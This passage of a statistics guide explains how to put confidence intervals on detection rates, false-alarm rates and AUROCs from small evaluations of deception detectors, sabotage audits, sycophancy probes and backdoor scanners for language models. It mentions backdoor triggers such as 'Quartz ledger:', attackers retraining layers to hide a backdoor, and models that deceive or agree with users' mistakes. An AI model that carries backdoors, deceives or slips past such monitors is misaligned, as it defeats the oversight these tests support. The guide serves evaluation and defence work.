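| 5 of 5 | 47.8% | 54.9% | 56.6% | 54.1% |
| 10 of 10 | 69.2% | 74.1% | 72.2% | 71.5% |
| 20 of 20 | 83.2% | 86.1% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| 50 of 50 | 92.9% | 94.2% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| 100 of 100 | 96.4% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 96.4% |

Subtracting any entry from 100% gives the upper limit on the false-alarm rate when a detector flags none of the same number of negatives.

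The exact two-sided interval for a detection rate still includes 50% when an evaluation catches five cases out of five. Audits of whole models often have fewer than five cases. The Anthropic audit described earlier caught all three saboteurs and cleared both of the other models, but by the exact interval, its detection rate could be as low as 29% and its false-alarm rate as high as 84%.

In the running example, with ten transcripts of each kind, the detection rate could be as low as 69% and the false-alarm rate as high as 31%. The test therefore can't quite rule out that the detector misses three in ten deceptive transcripts, or that it flags three in ten honest ones. A detector that did both would be useless for most purposes.

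Each of these two intervals has its own chance of being wrong. If each has 95% coverage, both will be right in only about 90% of studies. To be 95% confident in both at once, the researchers can use a 97.5% interval for each, which moves the limits to 65% and 35%.

Both limits also assume that the researchers fixed the threshold before seeing these scores. If they saw the scores first and then put the threshold in the gap between the two groups, a perfect count was guaranteed and the limits are too optimistic. The calculation also treats the ten transcripts of each kind as independent. If the ten deceptive transcripts are paraphrases of two scenarios and count as only two cases, the lower limit on the detection rate drops to 16%.

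### Bowyer and colleagues' simulations

Bowyer and colleagues tested these intervals on simulated evaluations where they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0% and 100%, then simulated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They calculated intervals for each dataset by several methods, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and measured the coverage.

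The Wald interval did badly on small tests. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Much of the problem comes from zero and perfect counts. When all true rates are equally likely, all counts are too, so a test with ten questions gives 0 or 10 in two datasets out of eleven. The Wald interval misses the true rate in all of these, so its coverage can't exceed 82%. With three questions, it can't exceed 50%. With 100 questions, zero and perfect counts are much rarer, but they still account for about 2 of the 2.5 percentage points by which coverage falls short of 95%.

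Bootstrap intervals also had too little coverage. Resampling ten successes always gives ten successes, so the interval collapses to a point, as the Wald interval does. The same collapse occurred on real data when Bowyer and colleagues put intervals on language models' scores on a 15-question mathematics competition.

The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage at every sample size tested. The exact interval's coverage was never too low, but the interval was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for simple rates like these, and both take only a line or two of Python.

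As in Bowyer and colleagues' clustered simulations, the data matched the Bayesian interval's assumptions. When they drew the true rates from narrower distributions, including one centred on about 83%, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, which is safer than being too narrow. A bigger limitation for detectors is that the main results average over all true rates from 0% to 100%, while someone testing a detector that probably catches nearly everything needs to know the coverage for rates near 100%.

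### Guaranteed coverage or average coverage

Statisticians have argued about this choice for decades. Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend against it unless someone insists on guaranteed coverage. For up to 40 cases they prefer the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval whose prior gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. They argue that a 95% interval should have coverage of about 95%, and that the exact interval's coverage is often well above that. The extra coverage makes the exact interval wider, on average by about 1/n for n cases according to Thulin's calculation, which is about ten percentage points with ten cases and one point with 100.

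The journal printed replies from several statisticians, some of whom disagreed strongly. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta objected to treating too much coverage and too little as equally bad. They also pointed to other exact intervals that are shorter than Clopper-Pearson. With 25 cases, the one they favour is at most 2.5 points wider than the Jeffreys interval. But these shorter intervals have odd properties. Thulin notes that the 90% version of the one they favour sometimes extends outside the 95% version for the same data.

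The disagreement is partly about what "95%" should mean. The exact interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The Wilson interval covers it about 95% of the time on average over all true rates, but less often for some of them. Defenders of average coverage reply that the shortfalls mostly occur when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%, a range they consider uninteresting.

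That range matters most for a detector. Suppose a detector's true detection rate is 98.3% and researchers test it on ten transcripts. In about 16% of tests, it will miss at least one. If it misses exactly one, the Wilson interval ends at 98.2%, just below the true rate, and with more misses it ends lower. The coverage is therefore only 84%. Brown and colleagues found that with more cases, this dip shifts to true rates closer to 100% but doesn't go away. For large samples, the lowest coverage in the dip is 83.8%. The exact interval doesn't have this problem, because for nine out of ten it extends to 99.7%.

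This error makes a good detector look slightly worse than it is. A lower limit that is too high is more dangerous, though the methods differ less in how often they produce one. If the true detection rate is just below the Wilson limit of 72.2%, the detector has a 3.9% chance of catching all ten and producing an interval that lies entirely above the true rate. For the exact limit, the chance is 2.5%. The Jeffreys interval is worse, since its lower limit for ten out of ten is 78.3%, and a detector with a true rate of 78% would get a perfect score 8% of the time. Brown and colleagues noticed this weakness and proposed a modified version that uses the exact limit for zero and perfect counts, so its interval for ten out of ten starts at 69.2%.

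The choice of interval rarely matters with 20 or more cases and a perfect count, because the exact, Wilson and uniform-prior lower limits are then within one percentage point of each other. From about 50 cases, the Wilson limit is slightly lower than the exact one. The choice matters when there are very few cases or when someone has set a minimum in advance. If a company requires a detection rate of at least 70%, a detector that catches ten out of ten cases passes by the Wilson and uniform-prior intervals but fails by the exact one. Nobody should deploy a detector because of that difference, and researchers should name the method before they run the test.

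The exact interval is better for a claim that one detector is safe to rely on, because overstating its performance does more harm than understating it, and its true rate is probably near 0% or 100%. Wilson intervals are reasonable for a chart of many detectors or models, where average coverage is closer to what readers care about. The Wald interval isn't a good choice for either.

### A backdoor scanner tested on six clean models

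In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tested a scanner that looks for backdoors without running the suspect model. It subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. A word or fragment that stands out far more than it does in clean models may be part of a trigger. The scanner flags a model if its highest score exceeds the highest score from a set of clean models set aside for this comparison.

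The first version flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and they scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Khilar then rescaled the weight differences to a standard size, and the scanner flagged none of the six. It still detected all 50 models with backdoors. The exact 95% intervals are:

| Result | Count | Exact interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
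| Clean models flagged, before rescaling | 2 of 6 | 4% to 78% |
| Clean models flagged, after rescaling | 0 of 6 | 0% to 46% |
| Backdoored models detected, all counted separately | 50 of 50 | 93% to 100% |
| Backdoored models detected, by design and seed | 8 of 8 | 63% to 100% |
| Backdoored models detected, by design | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |

The intervals for 0 out of 6 and 2 out of 6 false alarms overlap heavily, and the rescaled scanner could still flag nearly half of all clean models. The 0 out of 6 isn't a fresh test either, because Khilar introduced the rescaling to deal with those two false alarms. There is good reason to expect rescaling to help, since a lower learning rate changes the size of the weight differences, but measuring how well it works would require testing it on new clean models.

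The detection rate looks much better supported, but the 50 models share only four trigger designs, such as the phrase "Quartz ledger:". Khilar trained each design with two random seeds and then hid the backdoor in various ways. For a claim about new triggers, each design counts as one independent observation, so the lower limit is closer to 40% than to 93%.

Khilar's other results suggest that variants of the same backdoor behave alike. In a harder task, naming part of the trigger phrase, the scanner failed on the same design at both seeds under several hiding methods. Khilar treats these failures as one result rather than several that confirm each other. In another experiment, attackers retrained some layers on clean data to disguise the backdoor. The detection scores were identical however long they retrained, because the highest score came from layers they had not retrained.

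The weakest number is the threshold for Qwen2.5-0.5B, another model Khilar tested, because it rests on a single clean model. A second clean model from the same source would be as likely to score above the first as below it, so the scanner would have a 50% chance of flagging it. Khilar reports no false alarms for Qwen, but the one clean model could not have triggered any, because the threshold was set at its own score.

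A higher threshold might also have led to missed backdoors. The weakest Qwen backdoor scored only 1.34 times the threshold, while the highest scores of two clean models at the same place in the network could differ by a factor of two or three.

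## Putting an interval on an AUROC

A detection rate is measured at one threshold, but many probe studies never choose one and report only an AUROC, which needs a different kind of interval. The AUROC is the share of deceptive-honest pairs that the detector ranks correctly, but an interval meant for an ordinary proportion would overstate its precision. Suppose the detector in the running example had ranked only 90 of its 100 pairs correctly. The Wilson interval for 90 out of 100 runs from 0.83 to 0.94, which is implausibly narrow for a test with twenty transcripts.

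That interval is far too narrow because each transcript appears in ten pairs. A single deceptive transcript that scored below all ten honest ones would account for all ten mistakes. With a different transcript in its place, the AUROC might have been 1.0.

### The Hanley-McNeil formula

Hanley and McNeil gave radiologists a standard error that allows for this overlap. If A is the AUROC, n₊ the number of positives and n₋ the number of negatives, then

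SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋)

This works the same way as the design effect. Each pair adds its own variance, plus its covariance with every other pair that shares a case with it.

- A(1 − A) is the variance of a single pair, which the detector ranks either correctly or incorrectly.
- Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore the same random negative. If the two comparisons were independent, this would be A², so Q₁ − A² is the covariance between two pairs that share a negative. Each pair shares its negative with n₊ − 1 others.
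- Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Q₂ − A² is the covariance between two pairs that share a positive, and each pair shares its positive with n₋ − 1 others.
- n₊n₋ is the number of pairs.

In Hanley and McNeil's brain-scan example, the three terms in the square brackets are about 0.10, 1.02 and 1.91. If the pairs were independent, only the first term would remain, and it is only 3% of the total.

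Q₁ and Q₂ can be counted from the scores, but someone planning a study or reading a paper usually doesn't have the scores. Hanley and McNeil therefore offer a shortcut that needs only the AUROC:

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

These equations are exact if the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution. Hanley and McNeil tried other distributions and found that the standard error barely changed. For AUROCs above 0.8, the exponential distribution gave a slightly larger standard error than the others, so using it is conservative.

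For an AUROC of 0.9 with ten cases in each class, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. The terms in the brackets are 0.09, 9 × 0.0082 and 9 × 0.0426, which add up to 0.547. Dividing the sum by the 100 pairs and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.074. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be 0.03.

Reusing cases in several pairs still improves precision. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an experiment using each scan in only one pair would need about 100 pairs, or 200 scans, to match the precision of their 109 scans. By the same calculation, the 100 overlapping pairs in the twenty-transcript test give about the same precision as 16 separate pairs, while twenty transcripts could form only ten separate pairs.

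### DeLong's method

With the shortcut, two tests with the same AUROC and the same class sizes always get the same standard error. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, introduced a method that uses the actual scores and assumes nothing about their distribution. They developed it for comparing detectors, but it also gives a standard error for a single AUROC. It is the default in *roctab*, a command for ROC analysis in the statistics package Stata, and the Stata manual gives the steps.

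The method first gives each case its own success rate. For a positive, this is the share of negatives that it outscores, and for a negative, it is the share of positives that outscore it, with ties counting half. In the six-transcript example used earlier to draw the ROC curve, the only mistake was that a deceptive transcript with a score of 0.6 ranked below an honest one with 0.7:

| Transcript | Score | Share of pairs ranked correctly |
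| --- | --- | --- |
| deceptive | 0.9 | 1 |
| deceptive | 0.8 | 1 |
| deceptive | 0.6 | 2/3 |
| honest | 0.7 | 2/3 |
| honest | 0.4 | 1 |
| honest | 0.2 | 1 |

The average share in each class is 8/9, the AUROC. The next step is to calculate the variance of the shares within each class, dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of cases minus one. Here both variances are 0.037. Each variance is then divided by the number of cases in its class, and the two results are added:

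SE² = 0.037/3 + 0.037/3 = 0.025

DeLong's method gives a standard error of 0.157, and the Hanley-McNeil shortcut gives 0.153. The two estimates are also close on the brain scans, where Stata reports 0.0307 for DeLong's method and 0.0320 for Hanley and McNeil's.

DeLong's method and the shortcut can differ more when a few cases cause most of the errors. In the earlier test with ten transcripts in each class and an AUROC of 0.9, DeLong's standard error is 0.10 if one deceptive transcript scored below every honest one, with no other errors. It is 0.067 if the ten wrong pairs are spread over four deceptive and four honest transcripts, with the four in each class losing four, three, two and one comparisons. The shortcut gives 0.074 in both cases. A result that depends on one odd transcript is less certain, and only a method that uses the scores can account for this.

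Some statisticians call the per-case shares "placements". *Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates of the areas under receiver operating characteristic* (1997) examines how a variance based on them relates to the jackknife, which recalculates a statistic leaving out one case at a time.

### Resampling within each class

The bootstrap replaces the algebra with repetition. To put a bootstrap interval on an AUROC, researchers

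1. draw n₊ positives at random from the positives in the test, with replacement, so some appear twice or more and others not at all
2. draw n₋ negatives from the negatives in the same way
3. calculate the AUROC of this new sample
4. repeat the first three steps a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Stratified resampling draws from each class separately, which matches a study in which the researchers decided beforehand how many cases of each kind to collect. The *pROC 1.7.2 R manual* describes both stratified and unstratified resampling in a package that many researchers use for ROC curves. Unstratified resampling draws from all cases together and can fail when one class is very small. With three positives among 100 cases, about 5% of the samples would contain no positives, so they would have no AUROC.

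With only six transcripts, we can work out the bootstrap interval exactly. A resample has an AUROC below 1 only if it includes both the deceptive transcript that scored 0.6 and the honest one that scored 0.7, which happens about half the time. The interval runs from 0.56 to 1.

Resampling has to use independent units. If several cases come from the same scenario, the researchers should draw whole scenarios, as Rosenblat and colleagues did with books. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation of the area under the ROC* tested the ordinary bootstrap, which ignores this grouping, on simulated data with several observations per subject. When observations from one subject were very similar, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true AUROC only 63% to 82% of the time in several settings.

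### The logit scale

The plain interval for an AUROC is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, like the Wald interval for a rate. For the six transcripts, DeLong's standard error gives an interval from 0.58 to 1.20. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so most software cuts the interval off there. This hides the impossible values but doesn't change the lower limit, which matters more and may be too high.

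A better solution is to calculate the interval on another scale. The logit of an AUROC is ln(A / (1 − A)), the logarithm of the odds that the detector ranks a random pair correctly. An AUROC of 0.5 has a logit of 0. As the AUROC approaches 1, its logit grows without limit, so there is always room above the estimate. The interval on this scale is

logit(A) ± 1.96 × SE / (A(1 − A))

Dividing the standard error by A(1 − A) converts it to the logit scale, on which values near 1 are much further apart. The formula eˣ / (1 + eˣ) then converts each limit x back to an AUROC. The result is always below 1 because the denominator is larger than the numerator.

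The resulting interval extends further below the estimate than above it. For the six transcripts, it runs from 0.26 to 0.99, so we learn almost nothing about detection performance from them. The logit interval can't be computed when the AUROC is exactly 1, because the logit of 1 is infinite.

The following table uses the Hanley-McNeil shortcut for an observed AUROC of 0.9:

| Cases per class | Standard error | Plain 95% interval | Logit 95% interval |
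| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.75 to 1.05 | 0.64 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.051 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.75 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.032 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.94 |

With ten cases per class, an AUROC of 0.9 is good evidence that the detector beats chance, but the true value could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent. The choice between the plain and the logit interval changes the lower limit by 0.11 at that sample size, but by only 0.01 with 100 cases per class.

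### The smaller class limits the precision

Honest transcripts (negatives) are usually much easier to collect than deceptive ones (positives), but adding more negatives does little to make up for a shortage of positives. With ten positives and an AUROC of 0.9, the Hanley-McNeil standard error falls from 0.074 with ten negatives to 0.066 with 100 and 0.065 with 1,000, and it would stay at about 0.065 however many more were added. A set of 40 transcripts, half of them deceptive, would give 0.051.

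In DeLong's formula, the variance has one part for each class, and extra negatives shrink only the negatives' part. They make each positive's success rate more precise, but there are still only ten positives to average over.

The figure of 0.065 depends on the shortcut's assumption that scores follow exponential distributions. At an AUROC of 0.9, that assumption gives the positives' scores nine times the spread of the negatives', so most of the uncertainty comes from the positives. If both classes had bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, the standard error with ten positives would fall from 0.070 with ten negatives to 0.048 with 1,000. Swapping the class sizes, to 1,000 positives and ten negatives, lowers the shortcut's standard error to 0.029 but leaves the bell-curve one at 0.048. DeLong's method is therefore safer than the shortcut when the classes are very unequal in size, provided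 the smaller class has enough cases to estimate its variance.

A simple upper limit on the standard error avoids these assumptions. It is 1/(2√N), where N is the number of cases in the smaller class. Matching each case in the smaller class with a different case from the larger one makes N pairs with no cases in common. The share of these pairs that the detector ranks correctly has variance A(1 − A)/N. The AUROC is the average of this share over all possible matchings, and averaging can't increase the variance. The variance of the AUROC is therefore at most A(1 − A)/N, which is never more than 1/(4N). The limit holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the cases are independent.

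Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, used this guide to decide which prediction tasks to exclude when comparing twelve algorithms on patient records. For randomly generated tasks, they required at least 150 cases in the smaller class, which caps the standard error at about 0.041. They lowered the minimum to 40 cases for tasks that experts had designed to be clinically meaningful, because stricter definitions often left fewer patients. This raises the cap to about 0.079. The 27 scenarios in Bajwa and Poesio's smaller deception test would have fallen short of both minimums.

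Pollet and McDermott call the guide a heuristic and don't use it to calculate intervals. For good detectors, those intervals would be too wide. At an AUROC of 0.9 with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the guide gives about twice the Hanley-McNeil value. One of Pollet and McDermott's tasks, predicting circulatory failure, had 45 positives among roughly 5,200 cases, and the algorithms' average AUROC was 0.79. For this task, the guide gives 0.075 and the Hanley-McNeil shortcut gives about 0.040.

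Hoehndorf, Hiebert and colleagues (2013) also built intervals from a maximum variance when they ranked possible drug targets in *Mouse model phenotypes provide information about human drug targets*. They analysed only protein families with more than five known positives. For a family with six, the guide allows a standard error of up to 0.20, which gives a wide interval because six positives can establish little.

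### How often the intervals contain the true AUROC

All these formulas are approximations that work best in large samples. They are least reliable when a very good detector is tested on only a few cases, which is the most common situation in safety studies.

Cleves (2002), in *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, compared the DeLong, Hanley and McNeil, and Bamber (1975) methods for estimating the standard error of an AUROC. He simulated tests with 10 to 150 cases per class, 5,000 times for each combination of settings. With continuous scores and at least about 25 or 30 cases per class, the three methods gave nearly the same standard error, which was close to the true value. In smaller samples, all three tended to underestimate the standard error, and the underestimate grew as the two classes became better separated.

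Cleves also simulated tests that gave only four, six or eight different scores. In these simulations, Hanley and McNeil's standard errors were consistently larger than those of the other two methods and often larger than the true value. DeLong's method is therefore the better choice for monitors, which often rate transcripts on a short scale and produce many ties.

Knowing that a standard error is slightly off isn't enough to tell how often an interval misses the true value. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, measured coverage directly, with 10,000 simulated tests for most methods in each setting. With 20 cases per class and a true AUROC of 0.9, plain 95% intervals contained the true value too rarely. Coverage was 88% for Bamber's interval and 90% for one that assumes bell-shaped scores. It was 89% for the plain interval reported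 by the statistics program SAS, which, like DeLong's, takes its standard error from the data. These three methods had about the right coverage only in the easiest setting, with 100 cases per class and a true AUROC of 0.7.

The logit interval did much better. Its coverage was at most one percentage point too high in the small samples and about 95% in the larger ones. Its drawback is that it is wider. *A Wild Bootstrap approach for the selection of biomarkers* compares three kinds of interval on data from 26 cases and 41 controls, and the logit intervals were the widest.

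The plain interval fails because a lucky sample both raises the estimate and shrinks the standard error. Suppose a detector with a true AUROC of 0.9 happens to rank 98 of 100 pairs correctly in a test with ten cases per class. The standard error falls to 0.033 because the formula uses the estimated AUROC of 0.98 in place of the true one. The plain interval then starts at 0.915 and misses the true value, while the logit interval starts at 0.64 and includes it.

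Hanley and McNeil knew that the estimates are skewed when the true AUROC is close to 1. They suggested avoiding symmetric intervals when the equivalent number of separate pairs would include fewer than five ranked in the wrong order. At an AUROC of 0.9, that means fewer than about 30 cases per class. Kottas and colleagues' results suggest that this rule is too lenient, because the plain intervals still had too little coverage at that AUROC with 100 cases per class.

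Kottas and colleagues also propose an interval for readers who know only the AUROC and the total number of cases, n:

A ± 1.96 √(A(1 − A) / (0.75n − 1))

A small-sample correction widens the interval by 1/(2n) on each side, where n is the total number of cases. With ten cases per class and an AUROC of 0.9, the widened interval runs from 0.72 to beyond 1. Its coverage was similar to the logit interval's in small balanced samples. But a formula based only on the total can't account for a shortage in one class. When one class was nine times as large as the other, median coverage dropped to 76%, or 78% with the widening, while the logit interval's coverage fell only slightly.

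The same weakness affects any interval for a proportion that is calculated from an AUROC and the total number of cases. Stata can compute the exact binomial interval this way, and gives 0.816 to 0.942 for the brain scans. The guarantee that makes the interval "exact" for a detection rate doesn't apply to an AUROC, because an AUROC is not a share of the cases. In Kottas and colleagues' simulations, the exact interval's coverage ranged from about 92% to 98%.

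For most small safety tests, the logit interval with DeLong's standard error is a sensible default. The Hanley-McNeil shortcut can replace DeLong's standard error when the scores are unavailable, as they usually are for someone checking a published paper.

### A probe tested on 100 true and 100 false statements

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied whether language models that agree with a user's mistake have internally registered the mistake. One experiment trained a probe to recognise when a user was wrong, then tested whether the same probe could separate false statements from true ones. The test had 100 of each, on questions that the probe had not seen in training. The results for four open models were:

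| Model | AUROC | 95% interval | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.83 | 0.77 to 0.89 | Hanley-McNeil |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.90 | Hanley-McNeil |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84 | none | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.63 | five-fold cross-validation |

With 100 cases per class, the shortcut reproduces the first two intervals. Logit intervals would be 0.77 to 0.88 and 0.79 to 0.90, so the choice of scale hardly matters in a test of this size. For Mistral, whose interval is missing, the shortcut gives about 0.78 to 0.90, so we can't tell the three larger models' probes apart on this evidence. Pandey considers an AUROC of about 0.9 and a low false-alarm rate the minimum for a monitor in real use, and Qwen3-8B's interval only just reaches that AUROC.

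The last interval is the narrowest, but it comes from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. An interval based on the spread of the five scores can be very narrow if they happen to agree, and five scores are too few to estimate that spread well. For an AUROC of 0.61 with 100 cases per class, the Hanley-McNeil interval would be 0.53 to 0.69, almost four times as wide as the published one. This model's interval should be the widest rather than the narrowest, because the standard error grows as the AUROC falls towards 0.5.

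The Hanley-McNeil formula treats all 200 statements as independent, but they come in pairs, one true and one false for each question. The intervals may therefore be too wide, as with Bajwa and Poesio's paired transcripts. Resampling whole questions would account for the pairing.

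## Reporting a perfect or undefined score

Pandey's probes made enough mistakes for the usual formulas to work, but the detector in the running example ranked all 100 deceptive-honest pairs correctly. The standard methods all give an interval of zero width when the AUROC is exactly 1.0.

### Why the standard error is zero

In the formula from Hanley and McNeil, setting A to 1 removes every term:

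- A(1 − A) is 0.
- Q₁ = A/(2 − A) is 1, so Q₁ − A² is 0.
- Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) is 1, so Q₂ − A² is 0.

The standard error is therefore 0 for any number of cases. Calculating Q₁ and Q₂ directly from the scores gives the same standard error, because every deceptive transcript outscores every honest one.

DeLong's method starts with the share of each transcript's comparisons that are correct. All twenty shares are 1, so the variance within each class and the standard error are both 0.

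However often the bootstrap resamples the transcripts, every deceptive one still outscores every honest one, so every resample has an AUROC of 1.0.

These methods all estimate how much the AUROC would vary between studies from differences in how well the detector ranks the cases within one study. With a perfect score there are no such differences, so the estimated variance is zero. The R package pROC prints a warning when this happens, and its manual calls the result "misleading, as the variance is of course not null".

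### Treating pairs or cases as separate trials

When the proper formula fails, a substitute can give an interval that is too narrow. For 100 correct pairs out of 100, the Wilson interval starts at 100/103.84, or 0.963, but it treats the pairs as independent when they come from only twenty transcripts. Under a reasonable model of the scores, worked out below, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.96 would perfectly separate ten transcripts from ten others about a third of the time, and each time this nominal 95% interval would miss the true value.

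Another repair treats each case as a binomial trial. Anderson (2009), in *Roctab and binomial exact confidence interval*, asked a Stata mailing list about an "exact" interval of 0.00023 to 0.05006 that the program had printed for 109 cases and an AUROC of 1.0. Those are the limits for one success in 109 trials, so the program had apparently treated the AUROC of 1 as a count. Yulia Marchenko of StataCorp confirmed the bug and suggested using the interval for 109 successes in 109 trials, which starts at 0.967.

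Anderson was mainly interested in a dataset of 47 cases, for which the same workaround gives a lower limit of 0.925. But only 15 of the cases were positive, so the dataset could form at most 15 pairs of a positive and a negative case without reusing any. Fifteen successes in 15 trials would give a lower limit of 0.78. The manual for MedCalc, another statistics program, also recommends a binomial exact interval for the AUROC.

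For the running example, counting all twenty transcripts as trials gives a lower limit of 0.83. That may well be reasonable for a detector whose scores overlap smoothly, but it isn't guaranteed to be valid. Suppose a detector scores 17% of deceptive transcripts below every honest one and the rest above, so that its AUROC is 0.83. It will get a perfect result whenever the test includes none of the 17%, which happens about 16% of the time, while the interval is supposed to allow only 2.5%.

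### A bound from ten separate pairs

A valid bound needs only simple arithmetic. Match each deceptive transcript with a different honest one, which makes ten pairs with no transcript in common. A detector with a true AUROC of A ranks each pair correctly with probability A, and all ten with probability A¹⁰ if the transcripts are independent. An AUROC of 1.0 on the whole test requires all ten to be right, so its probability is at most A¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

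lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the number of cases in the smaller class. For ten, the bound is 0.741. The choice of pairs makes no difference, because with perfect separation every possible matching gives ten correct pairs.

This is also the one-sided limit on the detection rate after ten catches out of ten. Unlike the detection rate, the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so researchers can't invalidate its bound by choosing a threshold after seeing the scores, but they can still invalidate it by miscounting n. If the ten deceptive transcripts are paraphrases of two scenarios, n is 2 and the bound drops to 0.22, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

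The bound from ten of the 100 comparisons is the highest that holds for every detector. A detector that scores 26% of deceptive transcripts below all honest ones, and the other 74% above them, has an AUROC of 0.74. It perfectly separates ten deceptive transcripts from ten honest ones with probability 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. If a test includes none of the difficult 26%, the other 90 comparisons must also come out right, so they add no information.

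### A bound from a model of the scores

To get a higher bound, researchers have to assume something about how honest and deceptive scores overlap. Let F be the distribution function of the honest scores, where F(x) is the probability that an honest transcript scores below x. One convenient model assumes that the deceptive scores have the distribution function Fᵏ. If k is a whole number, each deceptive score behaves like the highest of k honest scores.

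The AUROC under this model is k/(k + 1). The honest transcript's score is one draw, and the deceptive transcript's score is the highest of k draws. All k + 1 draws are equally likely to be the highest, and k of them belong to the deceptive transcript. An AUROC of 0.9 corresponds to k = 9.

Ranking the transcripts by lottery gives the probability of perfect separation. Each honest transcript has one ticket and each deceptive transcript has k. The transcript whose ticket is drawn first gets the top rank, and all its tickets are removed. The next draw decides the second rank, and so on. This produces the same rankings as the score model.

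With k = 9 and ten transcripts in each class, the deceptive ones hold 90 of the 100 tickets. A deceptive transcript therefore takes the top rank with probability 90/100. If it does, another takes the second rank with probability 81/91, then 72/82, and so on down to 9/19 for the tenth. For perfect separation, deceptive transcripts must win all ten draws. Multiplying the ten fractions gives 0.073. In general, with n cases per class,

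P(perfect separation) = product over i = 1 to n of i / (i + n/k)

If the classes differ in size, i runs up to the number of positives, and n/k becomes the number of negatives divided by k. The formula gives these probabilities:

| True AUROC | 5 against 5 | 10 against 10 | 20 against 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 12% | 0.7% | 0.002% |
| 0.90 | 34% | 7% | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 57% | 25% | 4% |
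| 0.99 | 89% | 75% | 50% |

A perfect score on five examples from each class is unsurprising for a detector with an AUROC of 0.9. Even with twenty from each class, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 gets a perfect score only half the time, so a perfect score partly reflects luck.

The lower bound is the AUROC at which the probability equals 5%. For ten against ten, k is 7.64 and the bound is 7.64/8.64, or 0.88.

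The bound depends on the model assumed for the scores. The exponential scores behind the Hanley-McNeil shortcut are a mirror image of the model above and give the same bound when the classes are equal in size. Bell-shaped scores with equal spread give about 0.90. The bound is lower if the detector has a blind spot. For example, if a detector scores 29% of deceptive transcripts exactly as if they were honest and separates the others perfectly, its AUROC is 0.855, and it still has a 5% chance of a perfect result. A perfect result that gives an AUROC bound in the high 0.80s is therefore compatible with a detector that can't distinguish more than a quarter of deceptive transcripts from honest ones.

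Obuchowski and Lieber (2002) addressed this problem for radiologists in *Confidence Bounds When the Estimated ROC Area Is 1.0*. They found lower bounds without a formula by simulating scores from a model. Anyone who can simulate scores can do the same by choosing a model, lowering its true AUROC step by step, and stopping when perfect separation occurs in only 5% of the simulated tests.

The bounds for several test sizes are as follows, with the invalid Wilson limit for comparison:

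| Cases per class | Separate pairs | Fᵏ score model | Wilson on all pairs (invalid) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

*EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports several perfect scores for a scanner that looks for backdoors in models that process images and text. One experiment varied the share of training examples that carried the trigger, with backdoored models trained on four pairs of datasets at each share. At the two highest shares, the scanner's AUROC was 1.000, reported without an interval. If each pair of datasets counts as one independent unit, the bound from separate pairs is 0.47 and the bound from the score model is 0.63. The AUROC rose fairly steadily from 0.766 as the share increased, which makes a good scanner more plausible than those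 bounds suggest, but the two perfect scores add little by themselves.

The bound from separate pairs is the safer headline figure because it holds however the scores are distributed. The model-based bound is worth adding if the paper states the model and there is reason to think the detector has no blind spots, which is hard to establish from ten examples.

### Bayesian bounds

A Bayesian interval can also be computed when the observed AUROC is 1.0, because the prior keeps some probability on lower values. *A comparison of confidence/credible interval methods* (2017) examined 29 intervals for the AUROC in small samples, because researchers had little systematic guidance on which to use.

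A Bayesian limit depends on both the prior and the model of the scores. If every AUROC from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the test, the Fᵏ model puts 95% of the updated probability above 0.88, almost the same as the bound without a prior. Using A¹⁰ as the probability of the perfect result instead lowers the limit to 0.76. A sceptic might use a prior that falls linearly from its highest value at an AUROC of 0 to zero at an AUROC of 1, which lowers the limit with A¹⁰ to 0.66. The choice of prior still matters with ten cases per class, so a paper that reports a Bayesian limit has to state its prior.

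### Ruling out chance

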